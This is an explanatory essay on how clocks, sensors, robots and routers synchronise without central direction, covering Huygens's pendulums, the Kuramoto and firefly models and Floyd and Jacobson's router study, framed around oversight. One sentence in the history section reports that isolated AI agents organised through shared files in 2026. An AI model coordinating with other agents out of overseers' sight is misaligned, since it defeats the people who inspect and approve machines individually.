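# How populations of machines coordinate without human direction, and what this means for oversight

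## What it means for machines to coordinate without direction

Machines that each follow their own routine can settle into a common pattern without anyone arranging it. The earliest recorded case is a pair of pendulum clocks. Scientists and engineers have also studied such patterns in robots and traffic lights, and more recently in groups of programs built on language models.

In February 1665, illness kept Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch scientist who had invented the pendulum clock, in his room for a few days with two new clocks. *Huygens' clocks revisited* (Willms, Kitanov and Langford, 2017) explains that he hoped such clocks would let sailors find their longitude, and that a ship would need two in case one failed. Huygens reported in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome V. Correspondance 1664-1665* that when the clocks hung a foot or two apart, they beat together without ever varying, their pendulums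 swinging in opposite directions. When he disturbed the rhythm, it returned within half an hour.

Huygens then moved one clock fifteen feet away, and the two drifted apart by five seconds a day. He first guessed that the clocks had been affecting each other through the air, although a board three feet square placed between them made no difference. In a later letter, he attributed the effect to their shared support. Each clock hung from its own wooden bar, and both bars rested on the same two chairs. A swinging pendulum pushes its support slightly sideways, which moves the chairs and, through them, the other clock. When the pendulums swing in opposite directions, their pushes cancel and the chairs stand still. If one pendulum gets ahead, the pushes no longer cancel, and the chairs' movement brings the pendulums back to swinging in opposite directions.

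In other trials, Huygens hung both clocks from a single beam. In *Huygens's clocks*, Bennett, Schatz and colleagues (2002) rebuilt that arrangement with two small clocks on a beam mounted on a wheeled cart. They started the pendulums swinging in the same direction. Over several hundred swings, the pendulums drifted into swinging in opposite directions, while the cart typically moved by about a tenth of a millimetre.

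### From two clocks to a population

From here on, "agent" means a machine or program that senses something, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding each step. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which agents also have goals and plan by anticipating how their surroundings will respond. A self-driving car meets both definitions. A pendulum clock is at best a limiting case because it chooses nothing, but that makes it useful here, since anything two clocks can do requires no intelligence.

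A population is a group of many agents whose actions can affect one another. An agent's local rule determines what it does based only on what it can observe itself. The standard example is Craig Reynolds's 1987 computer simulation of a flock of birds. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, lists the three rules each simulated bird follows: stay close to the others, match their direction, and avoid crowding or hitting them. The birds form a flock even though none of these rules mentions one.

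Coupling is the influence of one agent's behaviour on another's, and it can be weak or strong. For the clocks, its strength depends on the weight of the support. Schatz told Science News in *Staying in Step* that a very heavy platform does not move at all, so clocks standing on it neither influence each other nor synchronise.

Huygens's chairs also show feedback, in which an effect acts back on its own cause. Their feedback was negative, meaning that a departure from the rhythm caused a movement that undid it. Positive feedback enlarges a departure. Groups of robots that must choose one of several options often use both, as Gershenson and colleagues describe. Robots that favour an option recruit others to it, and supporters of rival options inhibit each other.

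Self-organisation is order in a population that arises from local rules and coupling, with no central director. A person may well have written the local rules, and may even have picked them for the pattern they produce, but nobody tells the individual machines what to do while they run. The term also depends on a point of view. Gershenson and colleagues apply it when an outside observer perceives a pattern that no authority, inside or outside the group, has imposed. They concede that a formal definition is hard to reach because people disagree about what counts as a system or as organisation.

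### Command, common cause and interaction

Suppose that a hundred machines do the same thing at the same moment. Self-organisation is only one possible reason.

The simplest alternative to coordination without direction is command, in which one device or person directs the rest. R. L. Jones, an experimenter in Chester, used a regulator to make a group of pendulum clocks beat together, according to a 1911 report cited in *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks* (Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues, 2016).

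A common cause is a shared clock, program, model or instruction that makes agents act alike even though they don't influence one another. For example, when Huygens placed his pendulum clocks fifteen feet apart, they still agreed to within five seconds a day, at a time when clocks without a pendulum strayed by about fifteen minutes a day. The clocks had no significant effect on each other at that distance, but they agreed because Huygens had designed them on the same principle and adjusted them with the same care. Software makes this likeness easy to produce, because every copy of a program contains the same instructions. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) offers a possible modern case, because a shared warning could be enough to send many agents the same way.

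Interaction means that the agents influence each other. *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* describes signals that follow only local rules and exchange no messages. They still affect one another, because the cars that one light releases then arrive at the next. Anyone who looked only for messages between the lights might wrongly conclude that each light worked alone.

Separating two machines can show, at least in principle, whether they agree because they interact or because they share a common cause, such as being built alike. When Huygens moved his clocks apart, they stopped agreeing exactly, though they were still built alike. In practice, interaction and similarity often work together. Bennett and colleagues used clocks that ticked at about 1.33 cycles per second. The clocks synchronized when their natural rates differed by 0.0009 cycles per second, but ran independently after swapping the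 two pendulum bobs raised the difference to 0.0045, about a third of one percent of the ticking rate. The coupling could therefore synchronize only clocks that were already nearly identical. If the same holds for other machines, a population of copies should be easier to synchronize than a mixed one.

The distinction matters because each kind of coordination needs a different remedy. Switching off the regulator would have ended its control over the clocks in Chester. Removing a central controller would not fix a fault shared by every copy of a program, or stop two clocks on one beam from influencing each other.

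### Acting together, for better or worse

Agents are synchronised when they come to act at the same time or in the same phase of a cycle. Engineers also use the word for a fixed offset, such as the opposite swing of Huygens's pendulums. Coordination is broader and means that the agents' actions fit together. For example, traffic lights along a road are coordinated by turning green one after another, rather than all at once, so that a car meets no red.

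Agents cooperate when they coordinate to reach a shared goal or to help one another, sometimes to their own disadvantage. Sifakis describes something close to this when he writes of agents that coordinate to achieve the overall goals of a system. Collusion is coordination that harms an outsider, as when sellers keep prices high and buyers pay more. The word also usually implies an understanding between the parties, so it is awkward to apply to programs that have only learned to react to each other.

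Pendulum clocks can coordinate without any intention, and doing so can make them less accurate. Peña Ramirez and colleagues placed two large clocks, with five-kilogram pendulums, on a wooden table and started the pendulums in opposite directions. After about half an hour they were swinging in the same direction, and more than a hundred repetitions gave the same result. But the synchronised clocks ran slow. A clock completed 0.5003 cycles per second alone and 0.4935 when synchronised, a loss of about 47 seconds an hour. Comparing the two clocks with each other would not have revealed the error, because they agreed closely. According to the same group's theoretical work, a more flexible support would have made both clocks run fast.

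Oliveira and Melo (2015), in *Huygens synchronization of two clocks*, found a different drawback. They fixed two clocks to an aluminium rail on a wall, where small pulses of sound travelling along the metal were enough to synchronize them. A closing door or a stopping lift could temporarily disrupt the synchronization. While the clocks were synchronized, their shared period wandered, and when the experimenters stopped one clock, the other's period became about ten times steadier.

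Some of Huygens's contemporaries saw the problem at once. Robert Moray, his correspondent at the Royal Society in London, wrote to him that a member had called it a disadvantage for accurate clocks to respond so easily to the slightest movement. The second clock was a spare meant to check the first, and it does this poorly if the first clock influences it.

### How much order, and when it appears

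To follow a population over time, an observer needs a measure of how far its members are aligned. Physicists call such a number an order parameter, and it usually runs from 0 to 1. Take ten agents that each choose A or B, of which eight choose A and two choose B. Their alignment is the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the population:

$$\frac{|8-2|}{10} = 0.6$$

An even split gives 0 and unanimity gives 1.

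A value of 0.6 could arise by chance in so small a group. Ten agents that each tossed a fair coin would reach 0.6 or more about 11 percent of the time, and their average value would be about 0.25. With a thousand coin-tossing agents, the average falls to about 0.025, and a value of 0.6 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Even then, the value would not be enough to identify the reason, because command, a common cause and interaction can all produce 0.6.

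The measure also has to suit the pattern. Suppose someone scored Huygens's clocks by how closely their pendulums pointed in the same direction. Two pendulums swinging in perfect opposition would score zero, and the observer would record complete disorder even though their motion was highly regular.

Order often appears abruptly rather than growing in proportion to its causes. As coupling between agents increases, a population may stay disordered at first and then become ordered within a narrow range. The value at which this happens is the critical point. Similarly, cooling water from 10°C to 9°C changes little, but cooling it by one degree around zero turns it to ice. The amount of random noise in the agents' behaviour and the number of agents can also have critical values. The flocking models that Gershenson and colleagues review show such abrupt changes between collective states.

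Two clocks are too few for a truly sharp transition, but they show its general shape. *The rhythm of coupled metronomes* (2012) summarises earlier work showing that they do not synchronise when the coupling is weak. At an intermediate strength the pendulums swing in opposite directions, as Huygens observed, and when the coupling is strong, one swings while the other does not. Bennett and colleagues measured the boundary between intermediate and strong coupling. They defined coupling as the mass of one pendulum divided by the mass of the whole apparatus, which they estimate was about 0.005 for Huygens's clocks. When the pendulums started out swinging together, they always ended up in opposite motion below 0.0083, and the clocks typically stopped above 0.0125. Between those values, slight differences in how the pendulums started decided the outcome. Bennett and colleagues suggest that Huygens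 was partly lucky, because he had weighted his clocks heavily to keep them upright at sea, and the weight kept the coupling weak enough for both to keep running.

The size of a group also affects whether its members coordinate. In 1873 the English astronomer William Ellis saw two clocks on a common stand swing in harmony for days. When he tried nine, Peña Ramirez and colleagues report, the harmony disappeared, so the test on two clocks had been a poor guide to how the larger group would behave.

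### Where the idea comes from

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave self-organisation its first sustained treatment in print. His *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (1947) argued against the widespread view that a strictly determinate machine could not change its own internal organisation. The question mattered to him because the nervous system seemed to be determinate and to reorganise itself. By "organisation" he meant the rule that carries a system from its present state to its next one, according to *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook on his work. For example, some parts of a machine may act as switches. When the other parts reach a certain state, a switch flips, and those parts then follow what looks like a new rule. The machine has reorganised itself even though every step was determined.

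In 1962 Ashby reversed his earlier argument and held that, strictly speaking, nothing organises itself, because a description that includes the switches has a single rule, and that rule never changed. He was right about the rule, but most people now use "self-organisation" to mean order that spreads among many parts. He also believed that every isolated determinate system moves towards equilibrium. According to the notebook, this is an overstatement, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely, so a population with fixed rules need not settle into any pattern. His 1947 point that order can come from within a system of strictly mechanical parts still applies.

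The proposal to study machines as biologists study animals is much more recent. In *Machine Behaviour*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for a research programme drawing on many sciences besides computer science, and argued that people need to understand how AI systems behave to control them and limit their harms. Their co-author Iain Couzin studies collective behaviour in animals (University of Konstanz, *Machine Behaviour unveiled in Nature*). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the programme to agents built on language models. It compares the programme to ethology and psychology, which combine knowledge of an animal's or a person's inner workings with knowledge of the surroundings.

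Even that combination may not be enough for groups. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) argues that studying agents or their environment in isolation cannot fully explain what the agents do collectively, and proposes examining how their training and social interactions combine. Ellis's nine clocks illustrate the same point, and it became a practical problem in 2026, when isolated OpenAI agents organised through shared files. People usually inspect and approve machines one at a time, as a buyer might have tested each of Huygens's clocks alone and found nothing wrong with it. Because the behaviour belongs to the group, examining the members may not be enough to foresee, notice or stop it.

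## How coupled clocks synchronise

A short mathematical model shows what determines whether a population of clocks falls into step or stays scattered. It describes each clock by its phase and its natural frequency. The phase is how far the clock has gone through its current cycle, written as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, or 0 to 2π radians. The natural frequency is the rate at which the clock runs when nothing else influences it. Anything that repeats a cycle is called an oscillator, whether it is a pendulum, a heart cell or a sensor with a timer.

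### The Kuramoto model

The Japanese physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed the standard model in 1975. It has N oscillators, each of which influences all the others equally. Oscillator i has phase $\theta_i$ and natural frequency $\omega_i$, and its speed at any moment is

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+\frac{K}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

If oscillator j is slightly ahead of oscillator i, the sine is positive and i speeds up, while if j is slightly behind, i slows down. The pull is strongest when the two are a quarter of a cycle apart, and it vanishes when they are aligned or exactly opposite. K is the coupling strength, and dividing by N keeps the total pull from growing with the size of the population.

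With only two oscillators, everything depends on whether the coupling can overcome the difference between their natural frequencies, $\Delta\omega$. The gap $\phi$ by which the faster one leads changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=\Delta\omega-K\sin\phi$$

A sine never exceeds 1, so the gap can stop changing only if K is at least as large as $\Delta\omega$. If $\Delta\omega$ is 0.5 radians per second and K = 1, the gap settles at 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5. Both oscillators then run at the same rate, with the naturally faster one a twelfth of a cycle ahead, which engineers call phase locking. With K = 0.4, the faster oscillator keeps lapping the slower one. Bennett and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they swapped the bobs of their two clocks.

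For a larger population, Kuramoto's order parameter r measures how closely the phases agree. Picture each oscillator as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its phase. The average of all the arrows is a single arrow with length r and direction $\psi$:

$$re^{i\psi}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{i\theta_j}$$

The value of r is 1 when every phase is the same and 0 when the phases are spread evenly around the circle, because the arrows then cancel. A hundred oscillators with random phases have an r of about 0.09 on average. The measure works for anything with a phase, including language-model agents to which researchers assign positions on a circle.

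### Why order needs a critical coupling

The order parameter also makes the model solvable, because it can replace the long sum in the first equation:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+Kr\sin(\psi-\theta_i)$$

Each oscillator now responds only to the average arrow, with a pull of strength K times r. This creates positive feedback, because a better aligned population pulls harder on its members, which aligns them further. Synchronisation is hard to start, since a population with no alignment exerts no pull.

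To find where order begins, suppose N is very large and the natural frequencies have a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Let $g(\omega)$ be the density of oscillators at frequency $\omega$, where $\omega$ is measured from the peak. In a frame that rotates with the average arrow, the arrow stands still, so $\psi$ can be set to 0 and an oscillator's speed is $\omega-Kr\sin\theta$.

Oscillators whose natural frequency lies within Kr of the centre can lock. They come to rest, relative to the average arrow, at the phase where $\sin\theta=\omega/(Kr)$. The rest are too fast or too slow and drift around the circle. The drifters add nothing to r, because for every fast one there is an equally slow one whose contribution cancels it. The locked oscillators must therefore produce the whole of r by themselves. Adding up their arrows gives

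$$r=Kr\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos^2\theta\; g(Kr\sin\theta)\,d\theta$$

One solution is r = 0, which means complete disorder. Any other solution must satisfy the equation left after dividing both sides by r:

$$1=K\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos^2\theta\; g(Kr\sin\theta)\,d\theta$$

The density g is highest at its centre, so the right-hand side can never exceed $K g(0)\,\pi/2$. If K is too small for that quantity to reach 1, no ordered solution exists. Order first becomes possible, with r only just above zero, when the quantity equals 1:

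$$K_c=\frac{2}{\pi g(0)}$$

Only the height of the distribution's peak determines where order starts, not the shape of the whole distribution. *Stability of entrainment of a continuum of coupled oscillators* (2017) explains that this is because the oscillators at the centre synchronise first. The distribution further out affects how order grows.

The Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with long tails, allows an exact answer. If its width is $\gamma$, half of the oscillators have natural frequencies within $\gamma$ of the centre. The height of the peak is $1/(\pi\gamma)$, so the critical coupling is $2\gamma$, as *Correlations, fluctuations and stability of a finite-size network of coupled oscillators* (2007) also finds by a different route. Above that value,

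$$r=\sqrt{1-\frac{K_c}{K}}$$

If the width is 0.5 radians per second, the critical coupling is 1. At K = 0.9 there is no lasting order. At K = 1.1, r is already 0.30 and about 37 percent of the oscillators have locked. At K = 2, r is $\sqrt{1-1/2}$, or about 0.71, and 78 percent have locked. The others still drift, because a Lorentzian distribution always includes some oscillators whose natural frequencies are too far from the centre to lock.

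These formulas are exact only for an infinite population in which every clock influences every other. Real populations are finite, so their threshold depends on the particular frequencies of their clocks. *On the Critical Coupling for Kuramoto Oscillators* (2010) presents an explicit condition for finite populations, whatever the distribution of frequencies.

### Clocks that respond only to flashes

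The oscillators in Kuramoto's model influence each other continuously. Many real oscillators do so only at particular moments, which is called pulse coupling. A firefly responds when it sees another's flash, and a radio device can respond only when a message arrives.

The mathematician Charles Peskin made an early model of synchronisation in 1975 to describe the cells that set the heart's rhythm. He conjectured that such cells would always come to fire together, and proved it for two identical oscillators with weak pulses. In *Synchronization of Pulse-Coupled Biological Oscillators* (1990), Mirollo and Strogatz extended the result to any number of identical oscillators and any positive pulse strength.

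In Mirollo and Strogatz's model, each oscillator has a level that climbs from 0 to 1 during a cycle, quickly at first and then more slowly, like the charge on a capacitor. At 1 the oscillator fires and drops back to 0. All the others instantly jump up by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, or to 1 if that is nearer. Mirollo and Strogatz proved that almost every starting arrangement ends with all the oscillators firing in unison. They assumed that the oscillators are identical, that every pulse reaches all the others without delay, and that a pulse can only move an oscillator forward in its cycle.

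The oscillators synchronise because the curve flattens. A jump of a given height moves an oscillator forward in phase by a small amount where the curve is steep and by a large amount where it is nearly flat. A pulse therefore advances an oscillator more when it arrives late in the cycle.

Two oscillators, A and B, show the consequence. Take one of the curves that the 1990 proof treats exactly,

$$f(\phi)=\frac{1}{b}\ln\!\left(1+(e^b-1)\phi\right)$$

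where $\phi$ is the phase as a fraction of a cycle, and set b = 3 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. A pulse then moves an oscillator from phase $\phi$ to about $1.35\phi+0.018$. Suppose that A has just fired and B is at 0.60. After 0.40 of a cycle B fires, and its pulse moves A from 0.40 to 0.56. After another 0.44 A fires, and its pulse moves B from 0.44 to 0.61. At A's next firings B reaches 0.64, 0.69, 0.78 and 0.94. The time after that, A's pulse carries B all the way to 1, and the two fire together from then on because nothing distinguishes them any more.

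B has one starting phase, near 0.58, from which the pair would repeat the same alternating pattern for ever. This pattern is unstable, since any departure from that phase grows by a factor of about 1.8 per cycle. If B starts below that value, its phase shrinks towards 0 instead, and the pair still ends up in unison. If the climb were a straight line, every pulse would advance its receiver by the same amount, so the two pushes would cancel and the gap would never change.

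In a larger population, oscillators that fire together form a group, which captures others more easily because its pulse is stronger than a single member's. The proof shows that any starting arrangements that avoid capture forever occupy zero volume in the space of possible arrangements. A full round of firing maps this set of exceptions into itself while expanding volume, which would be impossible if the set had any volume. In a simulation of 100 oscillators, Mirollo and Strogatz saw little order at first, then a rapid build-up, and perfect unison by nine periods. A similar simulation in *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025), a review of oscillators that also move, took about ten.

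### Sensors and robots that flash

Wireless sensors often run on batteries and save power by sleeping. Neighbouring sensors must be awake at the same moment to pass data along, so a shared beat is useful even if none of them tracks the time of day. In *Firefly-Inspired Sensor Network Synchronicity with Realistic Radio Effects*, Werner-Allen, Tewari and colleagues (2005) set out to produce this beat with the firefly rule. One obstacle was that radios sharing a channel must take turns, so the closer the sensors come to firing together, the longer their messages are delayed.

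Their solution, the Reachback Firefly Algorithm, has each sensor respond one cycle late. Every message includes how long the radio delayed it, so the receiver can work out when the sender fired. The receiver stores these times until it fires itself, then makes all the adjustments at once. Suppose a cycle lasts 100 units and the flashes a sensor receives would together have advanced it by 25. Under the original rule it would fire at 75, but under the new one it fires at 100 and starts its next cycle at 25. Each sensor also delays its message by a random amount of up to 25 milliseconds, in a one-second cycle, to avoid collisions.

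Werner-Allen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 24 MicaZ motes, small radio sensors placed around one floor of a Harvard building. Two well-connected clusters had only a few links between them, and some links worked much better in one direction than the other. The team ran four experiments, each with a different limit on the jump a single message could cause. The spread is the time between the first and last sensor to fire in a round.

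| Largest jump per message | Time to synchronise | Median spread | 90th-percentile spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of a cycle | 284 s | 131 µs | 4.7 ms |
| 1/250 of a cycle | 344 s | 128 µs | 3.6 ms |
| 1/500 of a cycle | 678 s | 154 µs | 30.2 ms |
| 1/1000 of a cycle | 1,164 s | 132 µs | 0.19 ms |

Smaller jumps made synchronisation slower without making it noticeably tighter. The last column shows no clear trend, and one run per setting is too few to establish one. Occasionally a sensor fell out of step, sometimes by about a tenth of a second, and the group recovered within a few rounds. The experimenters never found the cause, but the disturbances were too large to be jumps made by the algorithm.

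A conventional protocol, in which the sensors elect one sensor as the reference clock, had a reported error of about 10 microseconds and sent messages every 30 seconds. The firefly method was less accurate and used more radio traffic, because its sensors sent messages every second. Its advantage is that no sensor has a special role or needs a list of its neighbours, so the network needs no repair if any one sensor is lost. Few groups have adopted the method, partly because it does not suit most commercial radio chips for sensors.

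Synchronised flashing can also help robots detect faults in one another, as Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) found in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*. Millard describes the system in a thesis on detecting faults in robots. Ten wheeled robots called s-bots watched each other's lights through omnidirectional cameras and adjusted their own until they all flashed in unison. They could then identify a failed robot because it didn't flash. Working robots drove over and gripped it to simulate a repair, and after 15 seconds it resumed normal operation. According to IRIDIA's project page of the same name, the group detected failed robots correctly and promptly and could survive fairly high failure rates.

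A flash, however, proves only that a robot can still flash. Millard points out that a robot with a dead motor keeps flashing in perfect time, and that such partial failures do more damage to a group than complete ones. In *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Christensen proposes that a robot stop flashing on purpose when it detects a fault in itself, but this helps only with faults the robot can detect. Supervising any machine by a regular signal has the same limit, because the machine may send the signal on time while doing its job badly.

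Later hardware is cheaper and easier to program. *Firefly synchronization of a robot swarm*, from the University of Klagenfurt, describes a demonstration by Agata Gniewek and Michał Barciś on Balboa robots, each carrying a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer. Gniewek and Barciś expect the algorithm to work in very large networks. In the Harvard simulations, however, the spread grew as the grid of sensors became larger, which suggests that larger networks may synchronise less tightly.

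Some machines have to move as well as keep time. Swarmalators are agents whose phase affects where they go and whose position affects how they synchronise. In a model from 2017, the Kuramoto pull between two agents' phases weakens with distance, while agents with similar phases can attract each other more strongly. Depending on the settings, the agents gather in a disc with equal or mixed phases, or form a ring in which phase changes steadily around the ring. Its agents can stay still, split into clusters or circulate in both directions at once. In 2020 Agata Barciś and Christian Bettstetter reported robots that followed such rules, and ground robots and drones have reproduced all five patterns. *Interplay of sync and swarm* reviews the theory and its applications.

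### What breaks synchronisation

Delay is the most serious problem for pulses that only push forward. *Desynchronization of pulse-coupled oscillators with delayed excitatory coupling* (2007) proves that identical oscillators, all connected to one another, cannot fully synchronise if such pulses arrive late. With delay, the flattening curve that brought A and B together drives them apart. Suppose that each pulse takes a twentieth of a cycle to arrive and that A is ahead by 0.01. B receives A's pulse at phase 0.04, while A receives B's at 0.06. A pulse that arrives at a later phase gives a larger push, so A's lead grows to about 0.017.

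Radio adds a further problem because a node cannot receive while it transmits, so two nodes that fire at the same instant may miss each other's pulses (Tyrrell, Auer and Bettstetter, 2006, *Firefly Synchronization in Ad Hoc Networks*). The Reachback algorithm avoids much of the trouble by reconstructing the true firing times. *Robust Convergence in Pulse-Coupled Oscillators with Delays* (Nishimura and Friedman, 2011) instead changes how oscillators respond to pulses. It shows that they can synchronise despite delays if a pulse advances the receiver at some phases of its cycle and holds it back at others. The result covers any connected network whose loop lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. A square of four agents with two-way links does not meet this condition, but adding one diagonal link makes it qualify.

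Oscillators can synchronise even when each is connected to only a few others. When every pulse reaches every oscillator, a group that fires together stays together. In a sparse network, outside pulses may reach only the members at the group's edge and break it up. But Mirollo and Strogatz found in early simulations that even a ring always synchronised, and they suspected that any connected network would. *Synchronization of Short-Range Pulse-Coupled Oscillators* later derived conditions for synchronisation in a one-dimensional chain where each oscillator influences its neighbour in one direction. These conditions are the same as those for full connection.

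Clocks with smooth, Kuramoto-type coupling get stuck out of sync more easily. For example, twelve identical clocks can form a ring in which each is influenced only by its two neighbours and is 30 degrees ahead of the next. One neighbour pulls a clock forward as hard as the other pulls it back, so the pattern persists as a wave that travels round the ring. As with Huygens's opposed pendulums, r is 0 even though the motion is regular.

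More connections can make synchronisation less likely. In the Harvard simulations, most groups of up to 20 fully connected sensors failed to synchronise when a single message could shift a sensor's timing by a fiftieth of a cycle or more. Grids where each sensor had at most four neighbours almost always synchronised with shifts of a fiftieth, and even a twentieth, of a cycle. This is probably because a sensor with many neighbours receives many pushes in each cycle and overshoots.

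Oscillators are harder to synchronise when their frequencies differ widely. In the Lorentzian example, doubling the width from 0.5 to 1 doubles the critical coupling to 2, so a population that had reached an r of 0.71 would lose its order. Stronger coupling does not always help. The biologist Arthur Winfree connected 71 neon oscillators with slightly different frequencies through a common resistor, and they never synchronised, however strong he made the connection. Variation from one cycle to the next matters too. According to Mirollo and Strogatz, the timing of the common American firefly *Photinus pyralis*, which seldom synchronises, varies by about a twentieth of a cycle, compared with a two-hundredth for a Thai species that flashes in unison.

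Identical oscillators, by contrast, synchronise in the 1990 model however weak the pulses are, provided the pulses arrive without delay. Machines built to one specification, with the same timer set to the same period, are nearly identical, so a slight, unplanned influence may be enough to synchronise them, as has happened to timers on computer networks.

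## How networked machines synchronise by accident

In 1988 Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson noticed that the routers on a network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were all sending their updates at the same moment. A router passes data between networks, and each of these sent an update on the routes it knew every 120 seconds. The routers had synchronised completely within hours of restarting after a failure, although network engineers usually assumed that machines running separately and starting at random moments would spread their messages evenly over time. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (1994), Floyd and Jacobson traced the effect to a single step in the routers' routine.

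### Packet losses at regular intervals

Regular losses of data elsewhere on the Internet suggested that the problem went beyond one laboratory. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent runs of a thousand pings, small test messages that the receiving machine returns, from Berkeley and other sites, at about one a second. At least 3 percent of those bound for Harvard or MIT disappeared, whatever the time of day, and the losses recurred every 90 seconds. The losses occurred at the core routers of NEARnet, a New England academic network. These routers exchanged updates every 90 seconds and could not forward other data while processing a large update.

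In December 1992, listeners to an audio broadcast of a workshop lost sound every 30 seconds. Each time, 50 to 85 percent of the packets were lost for several seconds. RIP, a common routing protocol, sends updates every 30 seconds by default, so Floyd and Jacobson suspected that these updates were the cause. They also found losses every 15 seconds on some paths and every 318 seconds on others, which they could not explain.

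A regular interval is weak evidence of synchronisation, because one router with a long list of routes could block traffic every 90 seconds by itself. Floyd and Jacobson concede that they had no direct evidence that NEARnet's routers had synchronised, so the Berkeley routers remain the clear case. NEARnet's losses ended after a software change let its routers forward data while processing updates. Synchronisation could still contribute to such losses, because a router that receives many updates at once stays busy for longer.

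### How two timers join

In Floyd and Jacobson's model, a router prepares and sends its update when its timer runs out. If another router's update arrives during this work, it processes that too. The router resets its timer only after finishing all this work. An ordinary update that arrives at any other time does not affect the timer.

Each router restarts its timer only after finishing its work, including processing any update from a neighbour. A neighbour's update can therefore delay the router's own next update, which couples the routers. If a router restarted its timer the moment it ran out, its neighbours would not affect its timing.

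Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers that all received one another's updates without delay. The routers' timers averaged 121 seconds and varied randomly by up to 0.1 seconds either way, as small changes in a computer's workload might cause them to. Sending an update and processing one each took 0.11 seconds, which was a rough estimate.

Suppose router A's timer runs out 0.05 seconds before router B's. A must send its own update and process B's, which takes 0.22 seconds in total. B starts processing A's update as soon as A's timer runs out, and its own timer runs out before it has finished, so it must also send an update. Both routers therefore start the same amount of work at the same time and finish together. They then reset their timers simultaneously, so A is no longer ahead of B.

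Two synchronised routers stay in step as long as their timers run out within 0.11 seconds of each other. Each timer varies over a range of 0.2 seconds, so the gap is longer than 0.11 seconds in about one round in five. The earlier router then resets its timer before the later one's message arrives, and the two are no longer synchronised.

### How a cluster grows or breaks up

A cluster is a group of routers that set their timers at the same time. Its members run slower than a lone router because each must process an update from every other member. A lone router's cycle lasts 121.11 seconds on average, while a cluster of five takes about 121.48. The cluster therefore falls about 0.37 seconds further behind lone routers each round, until it reaches one whose timer was due after its own and absorbs it. Router clusters absorb others because they run at a different speed, whereas groups of Mirollo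 and Strogatz's oscillators did so because their pulse was stronger.

Two formulas from the model describe the contest between growth and break-up. Let $i$ be the number of routers in the cluster, $N$ the number in the network, $T_c$ the time needed to process an update, $T_p$ the average timer setting and $T_r$ the largest random variation. With no transmission delay, the chance that a cluster loses a member in one round is

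$$p_{\text{lose}}=\left(1-\frac{T_c}{2T_r}\right)^{i}$$

This is the probability that the first timer runs out more than $T_c$ before the second. The chance of gaining a member is

$$p_{\text{gain}}=1-\exp\left[-\frac{N-i+1}{T_p}\left((i-1)T_c-\frac{i-1}{i+1}T_r\right)\right]$$

The inner bracket is the distance the cluster slips in a round, and the fraction before it measures how densely the remaining routers fill the cycle. The settings of the first simulation give these values:

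| Routers in the cluster | Chance of losing one per round | Chance of gaining one per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 7.9% |

Pairs of synchronised routers usually separate before a third joins them. Once a cluster has about five routers, it is more likely to grow than shrink, and a cluster of ten hardly ever loses one. A network can therefore look disordered for a long time and then synchronise quickly. In one simulation, all 20 routers synchronised within 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Another simulation used the same settings but different random numbers. Clusters of up to five formed and dissolved, and the routers were still unsynchronised at the end.

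### One router too many

The number of routers has a critical point, much as coupling strength does in Kuramoto's model. Below it, the routers drift apart even if a power cut has restarted them all at once, while above it they end up synchronised even if they start evenly spread. In Floyd and Jacobson's calculations, the critical point was nine routers when the random variation was 0.11 seconds, and 22 when it was 0.3 seconds. Near that point, adding one identical router can turn completely unsynchronised traffic into completely synchronised traffic.

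The exact numbers are less certain than the abruptness of the transition. To make the calculation manageable, Floyd and Jacobson assumed that the largest cluster changes by at most one router per round and that all the other routers are alone. The calculated times were two or three times longer than those in the simulations, and they call the analysis explanatory rather than predictive. Win Treese's preliminary experiments with a similar algorithm on a real local network also produced synchronisation.

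The layout of the network also affects whether routers synchronise. In a ring, every router has two neighbours and so the same amount of work, which lets all of them keep a common rhythm. In a star of five routers, the central one processes four incoming updates and each of the others only one. When all five send together, the central router resets its timer about 0.33 seconds later than the rest, so they soon fall out of step. As with the pendulum clocks, similar machines synchronise more easily, and Floyd and Jacobson expected trouble on the Internet of their day because most routers had a similar, small number of neighbours.

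### Why a little randomness is not enough

Floyd and Jacobson's main remedy is to vary each timer at random by a large enough amount. If the variation is less than half the processing time, two timers set together can never run out far enough apart to break up a cluster. A little randomness can even help synchronisation begin, because it lets the timers of lone routers drift until they coincide.

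With a variation of 0.3 seconds, the formulas give a cluster of ten a 13 percent chance of losing a member in each round and a 6.5 percent chance of gaining one. Floyd and Jacobson recommend a much larger variation of at least ten times the processing time, or 1.1 seconds in their example, which breaks clusters up quickly under a wide range of conditions. The simplest safe choice is to draw every interval at random between half and one and a half times the average, so a 30-second timer would run for 15 to 45 seconds. Updates would still be as frequent on average.

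RIP's specification already warned that routers tend to synchronise. It told programmers to add "a small random time" to the timer or to use a clock that processing could not delay, but it did not specify how small. Routers at the Xerox PARC research centre took about 0.3 seconds to process an update, so Floyd and Jacobson estimated that they needed at least a second of variation. A programmer who added a twentieth of a second would have followed the specification without solving the problem.

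If routers use a clock that processing cannot delay, they no longer affect one another's timing. But a common cause can still synchronise them. Routers that start together after a power cut will stay synchronised, because nothing moves their timers apart.

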